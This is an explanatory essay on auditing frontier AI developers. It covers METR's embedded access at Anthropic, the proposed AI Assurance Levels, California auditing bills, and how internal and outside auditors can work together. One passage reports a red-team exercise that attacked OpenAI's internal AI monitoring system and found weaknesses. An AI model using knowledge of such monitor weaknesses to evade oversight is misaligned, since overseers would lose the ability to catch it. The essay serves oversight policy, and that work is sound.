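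UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, another summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators who keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is flawed because a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to Reuters, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently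 become more open.

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, publishing the reviews on October 20 and November 5. According to NPR, METR's work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation. But METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, so these reviews don't show how much the new access adds. A harder test will come when METR wants to publicly disclose a serious failure by Anthropic's executives.

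### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need a way to tell a six-week review of selected tests from a thorough audit. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues propose one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want outside auditors to have deep, secure access so that they can verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors would also examine how the company uses its models internally, guards against theft, and makes safety decisions.

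Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. The levels run from time-limited audits at AAL-1 to continuous checking at AAL-4, which should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

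A higher level doesn't mean a safer company. An AAL-1 audit might find nothing wrong at one developer, while an AAL-2 audit finds three serious faults at another because the auditors could look more closely. If customers treat the level as a safety rating, they may prefer the first developer for the wrong reason. A developer could also choose a low level because it expects a closer audit to find problems.

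Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels aren't technically ready and that there are too few auditors. If demand grows faster than the supply of experts, audits could become box-ticking.

### What state law could change

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so California's choices could affect outside checks elsewhere.

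SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be better protected if somebody harmed by its model sued. This protection would give companies a strong reason to invite outsiders in, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, which was the problem in Gujarat. The attorney general could reduce that risk by assigning certifiers at random and having others repeat some of their work.

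AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by anyone on it. The register would help a regulator notice when several companies had complained about the same auditor. It would be less likely to catch an auditor who is too lenient, because a company that receives an undeserved clean report has no reason to complain.

### How each can use the other's work

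Outside evaluators with little time can start from what insiders have already found. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR interviewed key employees and received an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team (METR, 2025). METR again drew on a draft internal review for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This saves weeks of searching, but outsiders who look only at what insiders found will miss whatever they missed. Evaluators should therefore spend part of their time on tests they choose themselves and repeat a few of the internal ones.

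Internal auditors can do follow-up work that outsiders have no time for. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. An internal auditor can check every month whether OpenAI has fixed them, which those two people can't do, and can ask why OpenAI's staff hadn't found them first. An internal auditor could also use the list of questions excluded from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as a plan for the next audit.

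A board could ask outside evaluators and internal auditors to examine the same 50 transcripts without seeing each other's conclusions. If the outside evaluators found usable help with a pathogen in six transcripts and the internal auditors found it in only one of those six, directors would know that at least one group's standard was wrong and could ask both to explain the five disputed cases.

Either kind of audit can also become an excuse for skipping the other. A developer might say it needs no internal audit because METR has examined its models, even if METR never looked at who approves a release. Or it might turn outsiders away by saying its own auditors already see everything, although nobody outside the company could then check how good those auditors are. Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight. Before accepting either argument, directors could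 take their list of top risks, which shows the internal audits that tested each one, and add a column for tests by outside evaluators. Any risk that neither group has tested still needs an auditor.
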